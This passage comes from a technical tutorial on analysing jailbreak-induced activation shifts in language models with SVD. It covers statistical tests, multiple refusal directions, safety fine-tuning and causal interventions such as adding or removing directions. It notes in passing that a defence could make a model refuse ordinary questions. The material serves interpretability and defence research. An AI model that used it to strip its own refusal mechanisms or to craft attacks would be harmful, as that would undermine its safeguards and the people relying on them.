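| 16 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 1,024 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4,096 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The mean is clearly the better estimator when the constant push is weak, and the choice hardly matters when the push is strong. SVD is still better when some examples move along w and others move in the opposite direction.

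The same model shows why energy shares from samples of different sizes are not comparable. With s = 32, the direction w truly holds 0.8% of the energy. With 64 examples, v1 appears to hold 2.4%, compared with 2.0% for pure noise. With 1,024 examples, v1 appears to hold 0.9%, compared with 0.2% for pure noise. The larger sample gives a much more accurate estimate of w, even though v1's energy share is less than half as large. A small sample can therefore make a direction look more important than it is.

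An analyst can also use the theory to plan a larger study. *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) matches the representations of two different networks, starting with 200 pairs of examples. It tests the correlation along each candidate direction against both a random-matrix edge and 100 random permutations. It then estimates the strength of those that pass and predicts how many pairs each would need.

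A similar calculation works for shifts. In noise units, the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD/n is approximately 1 + s + g + g/s. Suppose 64 examples in 4,096 dimensions, so that g = 64, give an eigenvalue of 99. Then s + 64/s = 34, so s is 32 or 2, and only 32 is above the threshold of 8. With s = 32, the overlap formula implies that reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 570 examples. This calculation assumes equal noise in every direction, so any dominant direction of ordinary variation would count as signal.

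### Reference lines and significance tests

Plots of singular values in papers often include another line, the optimal hard threshold. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) derives it for reconstructing a matrix that is the sum of a few real components and white noise. The threshold is meant to select the components that give the reconstruction the smallest average squared error, which is a different problem from telling a shared direction from chance.

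For an n × n matrix with noise of standard deviation τ, the threshold is (4/√3)τ√n, or about 2.31τ√n, and the edge of the bulk is at 2τ√n. A component whose singular value falls between the two stands out from the noise, but its singular vectors are so inaccurate that including it would make the reconstruction worse.

For a 64 × 4,096 matrix, the Gavish–Donoho formula puts the threshold at an energy share of about 3.3%, above the edge at 2.0%. The direction with s = 32 has a share of 2.4%, which is between the two. A share below the Gavish–Donoho threshold is therefore not evidence that a shared direction is absent.

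A singular value above the threshold does not prove that the attacks share a direction, because the threshold's derivation assumes independent noise of equal variance. When the noise level is unknown, Gavish and Donoho set the threshold for a square matrix at 2.858 times the median singular value. If the ordinary variation in activations is concentrated in a few directions, the median can be small, and many components unrelated to the attacks may exceed the threshold.

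*SRAP*, the August 2026 study of a face-swapping defence, uses such lines only for reference. In its perturbations, a median of about 31 components exceeded the Marchenko–Pastur edge and about 23 exceeded the Gavish–Donoho threshold. *SRAP* says that counting these components is not a calibrated significance test, because an adversarial perturbation is not a simple signal observed in independent noise.

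The study also compared the spectrum with the spectrum of the same pixels after shuffling, and measured how far independently started attacks agreed. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space overlap by k/512 on average, so the study subtracted this amount and rescaled the result. Agreement peaked at around 45 components, well beyond the 31 above the noise line. This suggests that some components below the line were reproducible, so the line did not separate structure from noise in these perturbations. *SRAP* ultimately chose how many components to keep by measuring how well the defence worked.

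### How much data a stable direction needs

Even if the attacks do share a direction, v1 may be a poor estimate of it when other directions hold nearly as much energy. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the error. Let M be the second moment that unlimited data would give, M̂ the one from the sample, and λ1 and λ2 the two largest eigenvalues of M. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove that

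sin(angle between the true and estimated v1) ≤ 2‖M̂ − M‖/(λ1 − λ2)

where ‖M̂ − M‖ is the largest error, over all unit vectors, in the average squared projection. Earlier versions of the theorem measured the gap between eigenvalues of M and of M̂, which makes them awkward to apply before seeing the sample. This version needs only the gap within M.

The gap between v1's energy share and the next direction's can matter more than v1's share itself. Suppose v1 truly holds 30% of the energy and the sampling error is 0.02. If the next direction holds 5%, the bound on the sine is 0.04/0.25, or 0.16, and the estimate of v1 is off by at most 9°. If the next direction holds 25%, the bound is 0.8 and the estimate could be off by as much as 53°.

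The theorem also shows how much a few rows can affect v1, without any assumption about the noise. If all the rows have length one, removing k of them changes the sum of squared projections on any direction by at most k. Applying the result of Yu and colleagues to DᵀD then gives

sin(change in v1) ≤ 2k/(σ1² − σ2²)

If σ1² is 20 and σ2² is 8, removing one attack turns v1 by at most 10°, and removing three turns it by at most 30°. With six, the bound reaches 90° and no longer limits how far v1 can turn. An analyst who suspects that a few attacks are mislabeled can use this bound to judge whether those attacks could have determined the result.

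However, the theorem is often too pessimistic about sampling error in activations. According to the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), its guarantee for PCA is uninformative when d is much larger than n. With 64 examples, d = 4,096 and s = 32, the sample overestimates the energy in some direction by about 80 noise units, while the gap is only 32. The bound on the sine is then at least 5, which is useless because a sine cannot exceed 1, even though the actual cosine is about 0.56.

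Kamath and colleagues combine the Davis–Kahan theorem with a bound on how quickly M̂ approaches M. Their sample-size theorem uses the intrinsic dimension, defined as the sum of the eigenvalues of M divided by the largest. For shifts of length one the eigenvalues sum to 1, so the intrinsic dimension is simply 1/λ, the reciprocal of the energy share with unlimited data. If the second eigenvalue is smaller than the first by at least a fraction γ of the first, then to bring the estimated v1 within a distance η of the true one, it is enough to have a number of examples proportional to

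(1/λ) × log d / (γη)²

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, and doubling the intrinsic dimension doubles it. Doubling the number of coordinates from 4,096 to 8,192 adds only about 8%. A matrix whose first two eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.1 has an intrinsic dimension of 2 and a γ of 0.8. One whose first two eigenvalues are 0.1 and 0.08 has an intrinsic dimension of 10 and a γ of 0.2, so it needs 80 times as many examples for the same accuracy.

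The proof doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, so the theorem gives how the number of examples needed scales, but not whether 64 or 6,400 are enough. It also assumes that the examples are independent, and near-copies of a template aren't. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments needed less data than the bound requires. But those experiments measured fooling rates, and two samples can give equally effective perturbations that point in different directions.

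### Stability and what it leaves open

The split-half cosine measures stability directly. Repeating it with perhaps 100 random splits, keeping all attacks from the same template in the same half, shows how much the result depends on the split.

The split-half cosine for random pairs of unattacked prompts is a fairer baseline than the cosine between two random directions, which is typically about 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. If a network's activations ordinarily vary mostly along one direction, SVD will return roughly that direction for each half of a set of unrelated shifts, so the cosine between the halves will be high.

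A low split-half cosine can also mislead, because each estimate uses only half the data and both contain errors. In the spiked model, the errors in the two halves are nearly perpendicular, so if each estimate has a cosine of c with the true direction, their cosine with each other is about c². With 128 examples, d = 4,096 and s = 32, the estimate from each half has a cosine of 0.56 with w, and the split-half cosine is about 0.31. The estimate from all 128 examples has a cosine of 0.70 with w.

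The bootstrap repeatedly draws n rows at random from the n-row matrix, allowing repeats, and recomputes v1 each time. The spread of the resulting directions shows how sensitive v1 is to the particular mix of attacks. As with the split halves, it is better to draw whole templates than single rows.

Repeated rows can distort a bootstrap when n is much smaller than d. Random shifts in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so 64 of them give an energy share of about 2%. A bootstrap sample of 64 will often include one row four times, and that row alone then accounts for about 4/64, or 6%, of the energy. Because the bootstrap can inflate the energy share and pull v1 towards whichever row it repeats, it should not replace a null spectrum.

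No resampling method can rule out a confound present throughout the dataset, such as longer prompts in every attack, because both halves of the data contain it. The selection and wording problems described earlier can all produce very stable directions.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering on 36 datasets of behaviours with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and found that it was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. Agreement among the rows is therefore a useful sign that a direction will have a consistent effect.

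When Braun used seven types of prompt to compute vectors for the same behaviours, the vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well on average. So a direction can depend on the format of the prompts and still be useful. An analyst who used only one format might get a high split-half cosine and wrongly conclude that the behaviour has a single direction in the network. Comparing v1 across formats or attack families is a stricter test than comparing random halves of one collection.

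### Smooth and sequential data

When the rows are successive points in time, a dominant direction can appear by chance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) prove, in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, that most of the variance of a long random walk in a high-dimensional space lies in the first few principal components, even though no step favours any direction. Plotted on two of these components, the walk traces a smooth Lissajous curve, a looping figure made by combining two sine waves. They also found that the PCA variances of real networks' parameters during training resembled those of a random walk with drift.

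For a long random walk in many dimensions, the first centred component holds 6/π², or 61%, of the variance. Raw SVD of the displacements from the starting point gives v1 even more, 8/π² or 81% of the energy. These shares are so large because the rows overlap. For example, the displacement after 50 steps includes all the movement of the first 49.

This could easily happen with attacks that span a long conversation, if the analyst subtracts the initial activations from those at each turn and stacks the results. It could also happen with successive versions of an optimised suffix. Shuffling each column would not reveal the problem, because it breaks the resemblance between neighbouring rows and makes the null share far too small. Instead, the analyst could use a single row per conversation, compare the data with simulated random walks with steps of the same length, or analyse the changes from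 one turn to the next, which are independent in a random walk.

Smoothness across time or space has a similar effect. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) comment on research by Shinn and warn neuroscientists that a simple pattern in PCA may reflect what the method optimises rather than how the data arose. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the "phantom oscillations" that Shinn identified, waves that appear in the components when the data contain none. Noise, smoothness or small misalignments between examples can cause them. Each component typically has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more of the variance.

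*From Neurons to Neutrons* looked for this signature in a network that had learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei. The paper judged the network's leading components too structured to be phantom oscillations because they separated even from odd numbers of protons. In attack data, the risk of phantom oscillations is greatest when neighbouring entries are similar, as when an analyst stacks measurements from successive layers or token positions. Before interpreting a smooth rise or wave across the layers as a stage of the attack, the analyst should check that it appears in the attack data but not in unattacked prompts processed in the same way.

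## One direction, several or none

A shift matrix can pass every test against chance and still mix several groups of attacks that move the network in different directions. The v1 that SVD extracts from such a mixture may not match any of the attacks. This is a practical problem, because analysts studying refusal in language models have reported anything from one direction to eleven.

### What v1 makes of a mixture

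Suppose half the attacks are role-play prompts that all shift the activations by a unit vector a. The other half are optimised suffixes that all shift them by a unit vector b, at 60° to a. The sum of squared projections is largest along the line that bisects the angle between a and b, so v1 is 30° from each. Its cosine with each is 0.87 and its energy share is 0.75, although no attack shifted the activations in that direction.

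Attacks might still work after a defence removed the v1 component from every one of them, even with a share of 0.75, which would look like a strong result for a single direction. The defence would leave half the length of each shift, because sin 30° is 0.5.

For m families of equal size, with the same positive cosine c between every pair, the general rule is

energy share of v1 = (1 + (m − 1)c)/m

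and the cosine of v1 with each family is the square root of this. Eleven families with a pairwise cosine of 0.5 give an energy share of 6/11, or 55%, and a cosine of 0.74 with each family. Adding more families lowers the share only towards c, so v1 would keep at least half the energy however many there were.

Families of different sizes pull v1 towards the largest.

| Families | Energy share of v1 | Cosine of v1 with each family |
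|---|---|---|
| Two equal families, 60° apart | 0.75 | 0.87 and 0.87 |
| Eleven equal families, all 60° apart | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Split 70/30, 60° apart | 0.80 | 0.98 and 0.68 |
| Split 70/30, perpendicular | 0.70 | 1 and 0 |

When attacks form two perpendicular families, v1 has no component along the smaller one, as in the earlier example with families of 90 and 10 attacks. The mean shift has a component along both. In the 70/30 case, its cosine is 0.92 with the larger family and 0.39 with the smaller.

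The singular values alone can't distinguish a mixture of attack families from a single family that varies. Suppose all the attacks belong to one family, move 0.87 units along v1, and also vary along v2 by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With enough examples, DᵀD/n is the same as for two equal families 60° apart, and so are the singular values and vectors. A histogram of the projections on v2 separates the two cases. The mixture has spikes at 0.5 and −0.5, while the single family has one hump centred on zero.

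### Why later singular vectors need not be features

With two families 60° apart, the only direction in their plane perpendicular to v1 is a − b, the difference between the families. SVD therefore returns this direction as v2, although no attack moves along it. It shows which family an attack belongs to, and an analyst would be wrong to call it a second attack mechanism because it is a contrast between two mechanisms.

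SVD finds the right plane. Either pair of vectors, a and b or v1 and v2, can rebuild every row exactly, since a = 0.87v1 + 0.5v2 and b = 0.87v1 − 0.5v2. But SVD can't return both a and b, because the vectors it returns are always perpendicular and a and b aren't.

With eleven equal families, v2 to v11 are also not unique, because their singular values are all equal, each with 4.5% of the energy. Any ten perpendicular directions in the remaining space fit equally well, and a slightly different sample of attacks could give a completely different set. Even if a replication found v1 again, names given to the other ten vectors would probably not fit the new ones.

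A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a set of directions and rebuilds each input as a weighted sum of a few of them, usually with positive weights. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, so in the two-family example, an SAE that used one direction per row could return a and b themselves.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) compared SVD with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They contrasted biomedical with general text, and unsafe with safe responses. For each token of a positive text, they found the most similar activation in a batch of negative texts and subtracted it from the token's own activation. They trained an SAE with 16 directions on these differences and, separately, took the top 16 singular vectors of the uncentred differences. They tried both signs of each singular vector,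 so SVD had 32 candidates.

A language model interpreted each direction by describing how adding it to the studied model's activations changed the responses. Other language-model judges discarded directions that were irrelevant, unreliable or redundant. For each remaining direction, a judge named the main concept that the direction added to each of 128 responses. The consistency score was the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of those names.

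SVD had the higher average consistency in five of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. Both methods beat the difference-in-means vector in seven of the eight, though the filtering accounts for part of this. Randomly chosen individual differences put through the same filter also beat that vector in five of the seven combinations where any passed.

The methods found different concepts. On the unsafe data, the SAE's directions mostly concerned harmful subjects such as hacking or human trafficking, while many of SVD's concerned safety precautions and legal compliance. In one layer of Llama, the only SVD direction that passed the filter made the model use the word "online".

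The gap widened when Hiramatsu and colleagues tried to extract more directions. The table shows how many directions passed the filter and their average consistency, for the unsafe data at one layer of Qwen.

| Directions requested | SAE: survivors | SAE: consistency | SVD: survivors | SVD: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 0.44 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 18 | 0.54 | 7 | 0.35 |
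| 128 | 33 | 0.56 | 11 | 0.35 |

A likely reason is that increasing the number of singular vectors from 16 to 64 leaves the first 16 unchanged and adds 48 with less energy. A larger SAE instead learns all its directions from scratch and can divide a broad concept into narrower ones.

These results depend heavily on language-model judges, which named the concepts, filtered the directions and supplied the data for the consistency scores. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels to check the judges against. The SAE's directions also varied somewhat with the random seed. The SAE needs a lot of data too. They sampled 8,192 texts from each dataset and used a separate row for every token, so an analyst with a few hundred attacks will probably do better with SVD or a separate average for each family.

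A difference-in-means vector can also be a mixture of several directions. The SAE could reconstruct these vectors with an average cosine of 0.96, but only by combining 9 to 14 of its 16 directions. The average "unsafe" vector contained a component that pushed the model towards refusal. Separating out the SAE's version of this component changed the model's behaviour more than separating out SVD's version.

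### How many directions to keep

A common rule sets a threshold τ and keeps the smallest number of singular vectors whose combined energy share reaches it. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* calls this number the effective rank:

effective rank = the smallest k for which (σ1² + … + σk²) / (σ1² + σ2² + …) ≥ τ

The effective rank depends on τ. For eleven equal families with a pairwise cosine of 0.5, it is 1 at a τ of 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.95. Noise also raises the effective rank. For 64 unrelated shifts in 4,096 dimensions, the singular values are nearly equal, so a τ of 0.9 gives an effective rank above 50. An analyst should therefore report the rank at several thresholds and keep only components whose singular values exceed a suitable null spectrum.

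A more demanding way to choose the rank is to leave out one family at a time, compute the singular vectors from the others, and measure how much of the missing family's average shift lies in the span of the top k. The useful k is the one beyond which this amount stops increasing.

With the eleven equal families, the v1 of any ten has a cosine of 0.67 with the eleventh. Keeping all ten singular vectors doesn't raise this figure, because everything the eleventh family shares with the others already lies along their v1. Leaving families out therefore keeps one direction, the only one likely to help with an attack from a new family, whereas the 90% rule keeps nine because it counts the directions needed to describe these attacks.

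### Comparing the families

If the attacks are labeled by family, the simplest check for a mixture is to compute the average shift for each family and the cosines between these shifts. Noise lowers these cosines, just as it lowers the split-half cosine, so an analyst should compare them with the cosines between average shifts from separate samples of the same family.

A shared baseline has the opposite effect. Suppose the average activations for the original prompts and two attack families form an equilateral triangle. The average shifts from the original prompts to the two families are then 60° apart, so their cosine is 0.5. This happens even if the families have no mechanism in common, because both shifts start from the same point.

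A cosine of about 0.5 between two attack families is weak evidence of a shared mechanism when both use the same baseline. Comparing successful and failed attacks within each family avoids this problem because each family then has its own baseline. It also helps to compare the attacks with harmless prompts in several unrelated formats. If the harmless prompts' shifts from the same baseline also have cosines of about 0.5 with the attacks' shifts, we can learn little about the attacks from the agreement.

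Hierarchical clustering can organise a large table of cosines. It repeatedly merges the two most similar directions or groups, and the analyst chooses where to stop. Many analysts choose the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer each direction is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. But the silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so this method always gives at least two, even when all the families share one direction.

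### Eleven kinds of refusal

The single-direction view of refusal comes mainly from Arditi and colleagues' *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They computed a difference-in-means direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and reported that adding it made chat models refuse harmless requests and suppressing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same direction covers refusals for other reasons. For each of eleven categories, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were too incomplete to answer, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated it as a human.

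On Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.55. Joad and colleagues describe values of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, with 26 above it and 11 below. Clustering split the directions into a group of seven, mostly about safety and content policy, and a group of four, about missing information or abilities. The average cosine was 0.71 within the larger group, 0.64 within the smaller one and 0.42 between them.

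Based on a calculation from the published cosines, a matrix with these eleven directions as its rows would have an energy share of about 61%. Its v1 would have a cosine of 0.97 with the closest direction and 0.56 with the farthest. This is close to the invented example of eleven equal families, but here v1 represents some categories much better than others.

Sampling error doesn't explain the differences. Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, although in the smallest categories the samples must have shared many prompts. The choice of dataset matters more. When Joad and colleagues compared harmful prompts the model refused with harmless ones it answered, directions from a large pool of prompts had an average cosine of only 0.70 with the direction from XSTest, a separate benchmark. Two categories with a cosine of 0.6 may therefore differ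 little more than two datasets for the same category.

Ten of the eleven directions used harmless prompts from the same dataset, WildGuardMix, which may have inflated some of the cosines. For nine of these, the prompts to be declined came from other datasets, so the directions also reflect differences in style between datasets. The other two directions each took both kinds of prompt from a single dataset. Their average cosine with the four directions for missing information or abilities was only 0.18, compared with 0.48 for the four directions from SorryBench, which had no harmless prompts of its own. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the topics also differ.

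The eleven vectors had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations, despite their different directions. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the unmodified models refused half of each. At the strongest setting on Gemma, every vector raised refusals to at least 92% for both kinds of request. Results on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B were mostly similar, but the vector for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50%.

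Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because the vectors' effects can't differ much when the model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 38% to 82% of harmless requests, depending on the vector, but 91% to 99% of harmful ones.

The vectors also changed the kind of refusal. When Joad and colleagues added the vector for requests that treat the model as human, a language-model judge classified all of Gemma's refusals as claims that it lacked an ability. With the vector for incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals were complaints that the request was unclear. The safety vectors mostly produced objections on legal or ethical grounds. The differences were less clear on Llama, where the vector for human-like requests most often produced a safety objection.

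Joad and colleagues explain this pattern with a core of SAE features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to each kind. In each of three layers, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active for refused harmful prompts than for answered harmless ones. They made one list of the top 1,000 features for each of eleven categories, and 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared in every list. This overlap may overstate the size of the core, because an SAE activates few features at any one token. If fewer than 1,000 features distinguish the two groups, the remaining places in each list would go to tied features, and software may break those ties the same way every time. The smaller lists of ten features that they used for steering are better evidence, because adding the average of those features' directions also raised refusals, and random features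 had a much weaker effect.

### What safety training changes

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* approaches the problem through fine-tuning instead of prompts. Its researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse several families of jailbreaks, which cut the average harmfulness score of its responses from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they then fitted a linear rule that predicts the activations after training from those before it:

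activations after training ≈ Wx + b

where x is the activation vector before training. The predicted shift is (W − I)x + b, and they applied SVD to W − I, where I is the identity matrix.

The study uses the right singular vectors of this matrix, which are the directions in the old activations that most affect the size of the shift. They need a different interpretation from the singular vectors of a matrix whose rows are shifts. A shift that is the same for every prompt goes entirely into b and does not affect W − I. Like centred PCA, the method can therefore miss a shift that all the examples share.

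After supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 in the last layer. In later layers, the top singular vector predicted refusals about as well as a trained probe did. This is good evidence that one direction can be enough for prediction.

Some of the later vectors also seemed to have specific meanings. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* traced each one to the words in the prompt that contributed most to it. In layer 14, one vector responded to hypothetical or fictional framing, another to mentions of ChatGPT, and a third to instructions to begin the answer cheerfully. Removing that last vector from the activations weakened the trained refusals mainly for one family of jailbreaks that uses such instructions. A later singular vector can therefore correspond to a feature, but it took an intervention to show this. SVD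 requires the vectors to be perpendicular, which gives no reason to expect them to correspond to features in general.

The study also suggests that the probe combines several safety features, because the best of the first 100 singular vectors predicted refusal nearly as well as the probe, although its cosine with the probe was near zero. Picking the best of 100 makes that vector's predictions look better than they are. The near-zero cosines also limit how much of the probe these vectors can explain. If every cosine were 0.05 in absolute value, the 100 vectors together would account for only a quarter of the probe's squared length.

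In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that influence refusal independently of one another. They also found that perpendicular directions need not be independent, because changing the activations along one altered how strongly later layers represented the other. An analyst therefore can't assume that v1 and v2 are separate mechanisms, since SVD guarantees only that they are perpendicular at the layer the analyst measured.

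### When the families share nothing

If the families are unrelated, v1 mostly follows the largest or most tightly clustered one. Leaving out one family at a time reveals this, because the direction computed from the others has a cosine near zero with the direction of the omitted family. This would fit Gao and colleagues' account, in which a jailbreak works by moving the activations out of a bounded region, and the direction they move in may not matter.

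In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B for seven jailbreak families on three principal components. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts. But the plots show where the attacked prompts ended up, not how the attacks moved them. Two attacks that move prompts from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (5, 5) to (6, 5) produce identical shifts but end in different places. The three components may also leave out a direction that the families share.

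Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the plots whether a shared safety direction exists. They cited the variation between families as a reason to build a defence that doesn't use a fixed direction. It scales the updates that one layer makes to the activations. On two of the models they tested, it blocked an average of 97% and 98% of attacks. This shows that a defence can work without a shared direction, but the families may still have one.

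### The best case for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues' view can accommodate much of this evidence if it means that different refusals share one component, and not that their directions are identical. Suppose each of eleven directions is an equal mix of a common direction w and a perpendicular part of its own:

direction of family i = (w + uᵢ)/√2

where w and all the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors. Every pair of families then has a cosine of 0.5, and each family has a cosine of 0.71 with w. The v1 of all eleven has a cosine of 0.96 with w, because averaging over the families shrinks the individual parts. SVD would recover the common direction well even though v1 held only 55% of the energy.

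Several features could detect different reasons to refuse and feed into one decision. An analyst would then find many directions early in the network and one near the point where the model's answer becomes fixed. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that almost all of their vectors increased refusal, though its form varied. It also fits the results on safety training, in which the later singular vectors of layer 14 seemed to affect refusal partly by strengthening or weakening the top vector of a later layer.

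The interventions support a shared direction less than the summary in Joad and colleagues' paper suggests. They report that removing a direction computed from all eleven categories affected refusals broadly, while most directions from a single category transferred poorly. But the figures the summary gives for this mixed direction match the appendix's figures for other ways of choosing the prompts, and the mixed direction's own average effect was only about half as large. The equilateral triangle could also explain the cosines, since unrelated families with a shared baseline produce the same table as families with a common w.

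These studies mostly derive their directions from prompts that a model refuses or from training that teaches it to refuse. A successful jailbreak might reverse the common component, but it might also act on a feature that only some refusals depend on, or prevent the model from recognising the request as harmful. Finding out whether different types of jailbreak have similar vectors therefore requires measuring the shifts that the attacks themselves produce.

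## Testing whether the direction causes the behaviour

A direction can be stronger than expected by chance and appear in every attack family, yet have no effect on the network's behaviour. SVD uses only the shifts, not what later layers compute from them, so an analyst needs to intervene on v1 to learn whether it affects that behaviour.

### Variance and sensitivity

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates and the network's output depends only on the second. Across many inputs, the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. The direction of greatest variance, (1, 0), accounts for 99% of the total variance, but moving the activations along it doesn't change the output. The direction that does affect the output, (0, 1), is at right angles to it.

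Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, draw this distinction with a technique from uncertainty quantification, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. They take a function c(x), such as the network's loss, compute its gradient ∇c at many inputs, and average the outer products:

C = average of ∇c(x)∇c(x)ᵀ

The average squared slope of c along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, which is largest along the top eigenvectors of C. These span the active subspace. In the example, every gradient is a multiple of (0, 1), so the active subspace is that axis. PCA applies the same algebra to the data instead of the gradients, and Cui and colleagues point out that the data vary along its first component, but c may not change much along it.

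In VGG-19 trained on small photographs, dozens of directions could account for 95% of the squared slope, even with tens of thousands of neurons. A direction chosen from the data alone could easily miss most of that sensitivity. However, gradients describe only the effect of small pushes. When a network is very confident, its loss may barely change near the input, even though a longer push could still change its answer.

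High sensitivity isn't enough either, because attacks may never move the activations along the most sensitive direction. If g is the gradient of the output at one input and d is the attack's shift, the output changes by about g·d. The part of the shift along a unit vector v contributes

(d·v)(g·v)

to this change. SVD maximises the average square of d·v, which measures how far the attacks move along v. An active subspace maximises the average square of g·v, which measures how strongly the output responds. If attacks work through a direction, the product of the two must be large.

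### A direction that is mostly inert

A direction can change the behaviour even if most of it has no effect. Suppose every successful attack produces the shift (5, 1). The first coordinate reflects the attack's template and doesn't affect the behaviour, while the network complies once the second coordinate has risen by 1. Then v1 is (5, 1)/√26, and its energy share and split-half cosine are both 1.

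Adding √26 times v1 to an unattacked input reproduces the attack's shift, so the network complies. Removing the v1 component from an attacked input undoes the shift. Both interventions succeed even though the first coordinate, which accounts for 25/26 (96%) of v1's squared length, has no effect. A push along v1 must be 5.1 units long to raise the second coordinate by 1, while a push along the causal axis, (0, 1), needs to be only 1 unit long.

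The inert part causes problems for detectors and defences that use v1. A harmless prompt in the same template has the shift (5, 0). Its projection on v1 is 4.9, against 5.1 for an attack, so a detector based on v1 would barely distinguish the two. A defence that removed the v1 component would turn (5, 0) into (0.19, −0.96), which would push the harmless prompt almost as far away from compliance as an attack pushes towards it. The model might then start refusing ordinary questions.

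### The tests and their outcomes

The table lists the tests in the order in which an analyst might run them.

| Test | A positive result shows | A negative result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Add v1 to unattacked inputs | A push along v1 is sufficient for the behaviour | v1 only accompanies the behaviour, or the push is too short |
| Remove v1 from attacked inputs | The attacks need their movement along v1 | v1 is irrelevant, or other directions can replace it |
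| Vary the length of the push | The effect grows with the dose | Sudden jumps or reversals point to general disruption |
| Push equally far along control directions | v1 has a stronger effect than they do | Any push of that length would do |
| Push along a direction from failed attacks | v1 has a stronger effect, so it has to do with success | v1 reflects attempts, not successes |
| Remove v1 from a family left out of the SVD | v1 matters for attacks that did not determine it | v1 is specific to the families that did |
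| Measure ordinary tasks | The effect is limited to the behaviour | v1 also carries other functions |
| Examine each example | The push works on most inputs | The average hides opposite effects |

### Adding and removing

Adding v1 replaces the activations h with h + αv1, where α is the length of the push. For removal, many analysts subtract the whole component, (h·v1)v1. This also deletes whatever component the network had before the attack, which may serve some other purpose. A more precise intervention restores the component to its value in the unattacked run:

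h(attacked) − [(h(attacked) − h(original))·v1] v1

This is a form of activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as replacing some of the activity in one run of a network with activity from another. Swapping the other way, from the attacked run into the original one, tests sufficiency without having to choose α.

Adding a direction and removing it can lead to different conclusions. If either of two directions can trigger the behaviour, adding one is enough, but removing one from an attack that uses both won't stop it. If the behaviour requires both directions, removing either stops it, but adding only one won't trigger it. An analyst who runs only one of the tests could therefore reject a direction that contributes to the behaviour.

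*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patched activations in both directions between a language model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning, which had accuracies of about 0.19 and 0.41. The patches used an eight-dimensional subspace made up of the mean activation difference and the seven leading directions that remained after removing it. Patching the original model's component in this subspace into the trained model eliminated 75% of the accuracy gap, and the reverse patch recovered 50%. Patching the mean direction alone eliminated only 22%. A dominant direction can therefore have a real effect and still account for a small part of what the examples have in common.

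It also helps to patch everything except the direction. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) tried this on a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Without the examples, accuracy was 40.0%. Patching in all 4,096 dimensions from a run with the examples raised it to 65.5%, and patching in a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%. Patching in only the other 4,023 dimensions left accuracy at 40.0%, which is good evidence that they could not restore the behaviour by themselves.

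*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) adds a rescue test. The test disables earlier-layer connections that help build a model's refusal vector, then restores the activations' component along that vector. If refusal returns, disabling the connections probably suppressed it by changing that component, not through some other effect.

### Doses and control directions

Adding any large enough vector to a network's activations disrupts its output, so an effect at a single size is weak evidence that v1 causes the behaviour. An analyst should test several positive and negative multiples of v1, as well as zero, and record the quality of the output at each. If v1 causes the behaviour, the effect should normally grow steadily with the size of the multiple before the output deteriorates. An effect that appears only once the answers become incoherent is probably due to the disruption.

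Control directions of the same length measure that disturbance directly. With 19 random control directions, v1 would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect if it were no different from them. But random directions are an easy standard to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of about 1/64, or 0.016, along any given axis. The v1 of the (5, 1) example has a component of 0.196 along the causal axis, so it would have a much larger effect than most random controls even though 96% of its squared length is inert.

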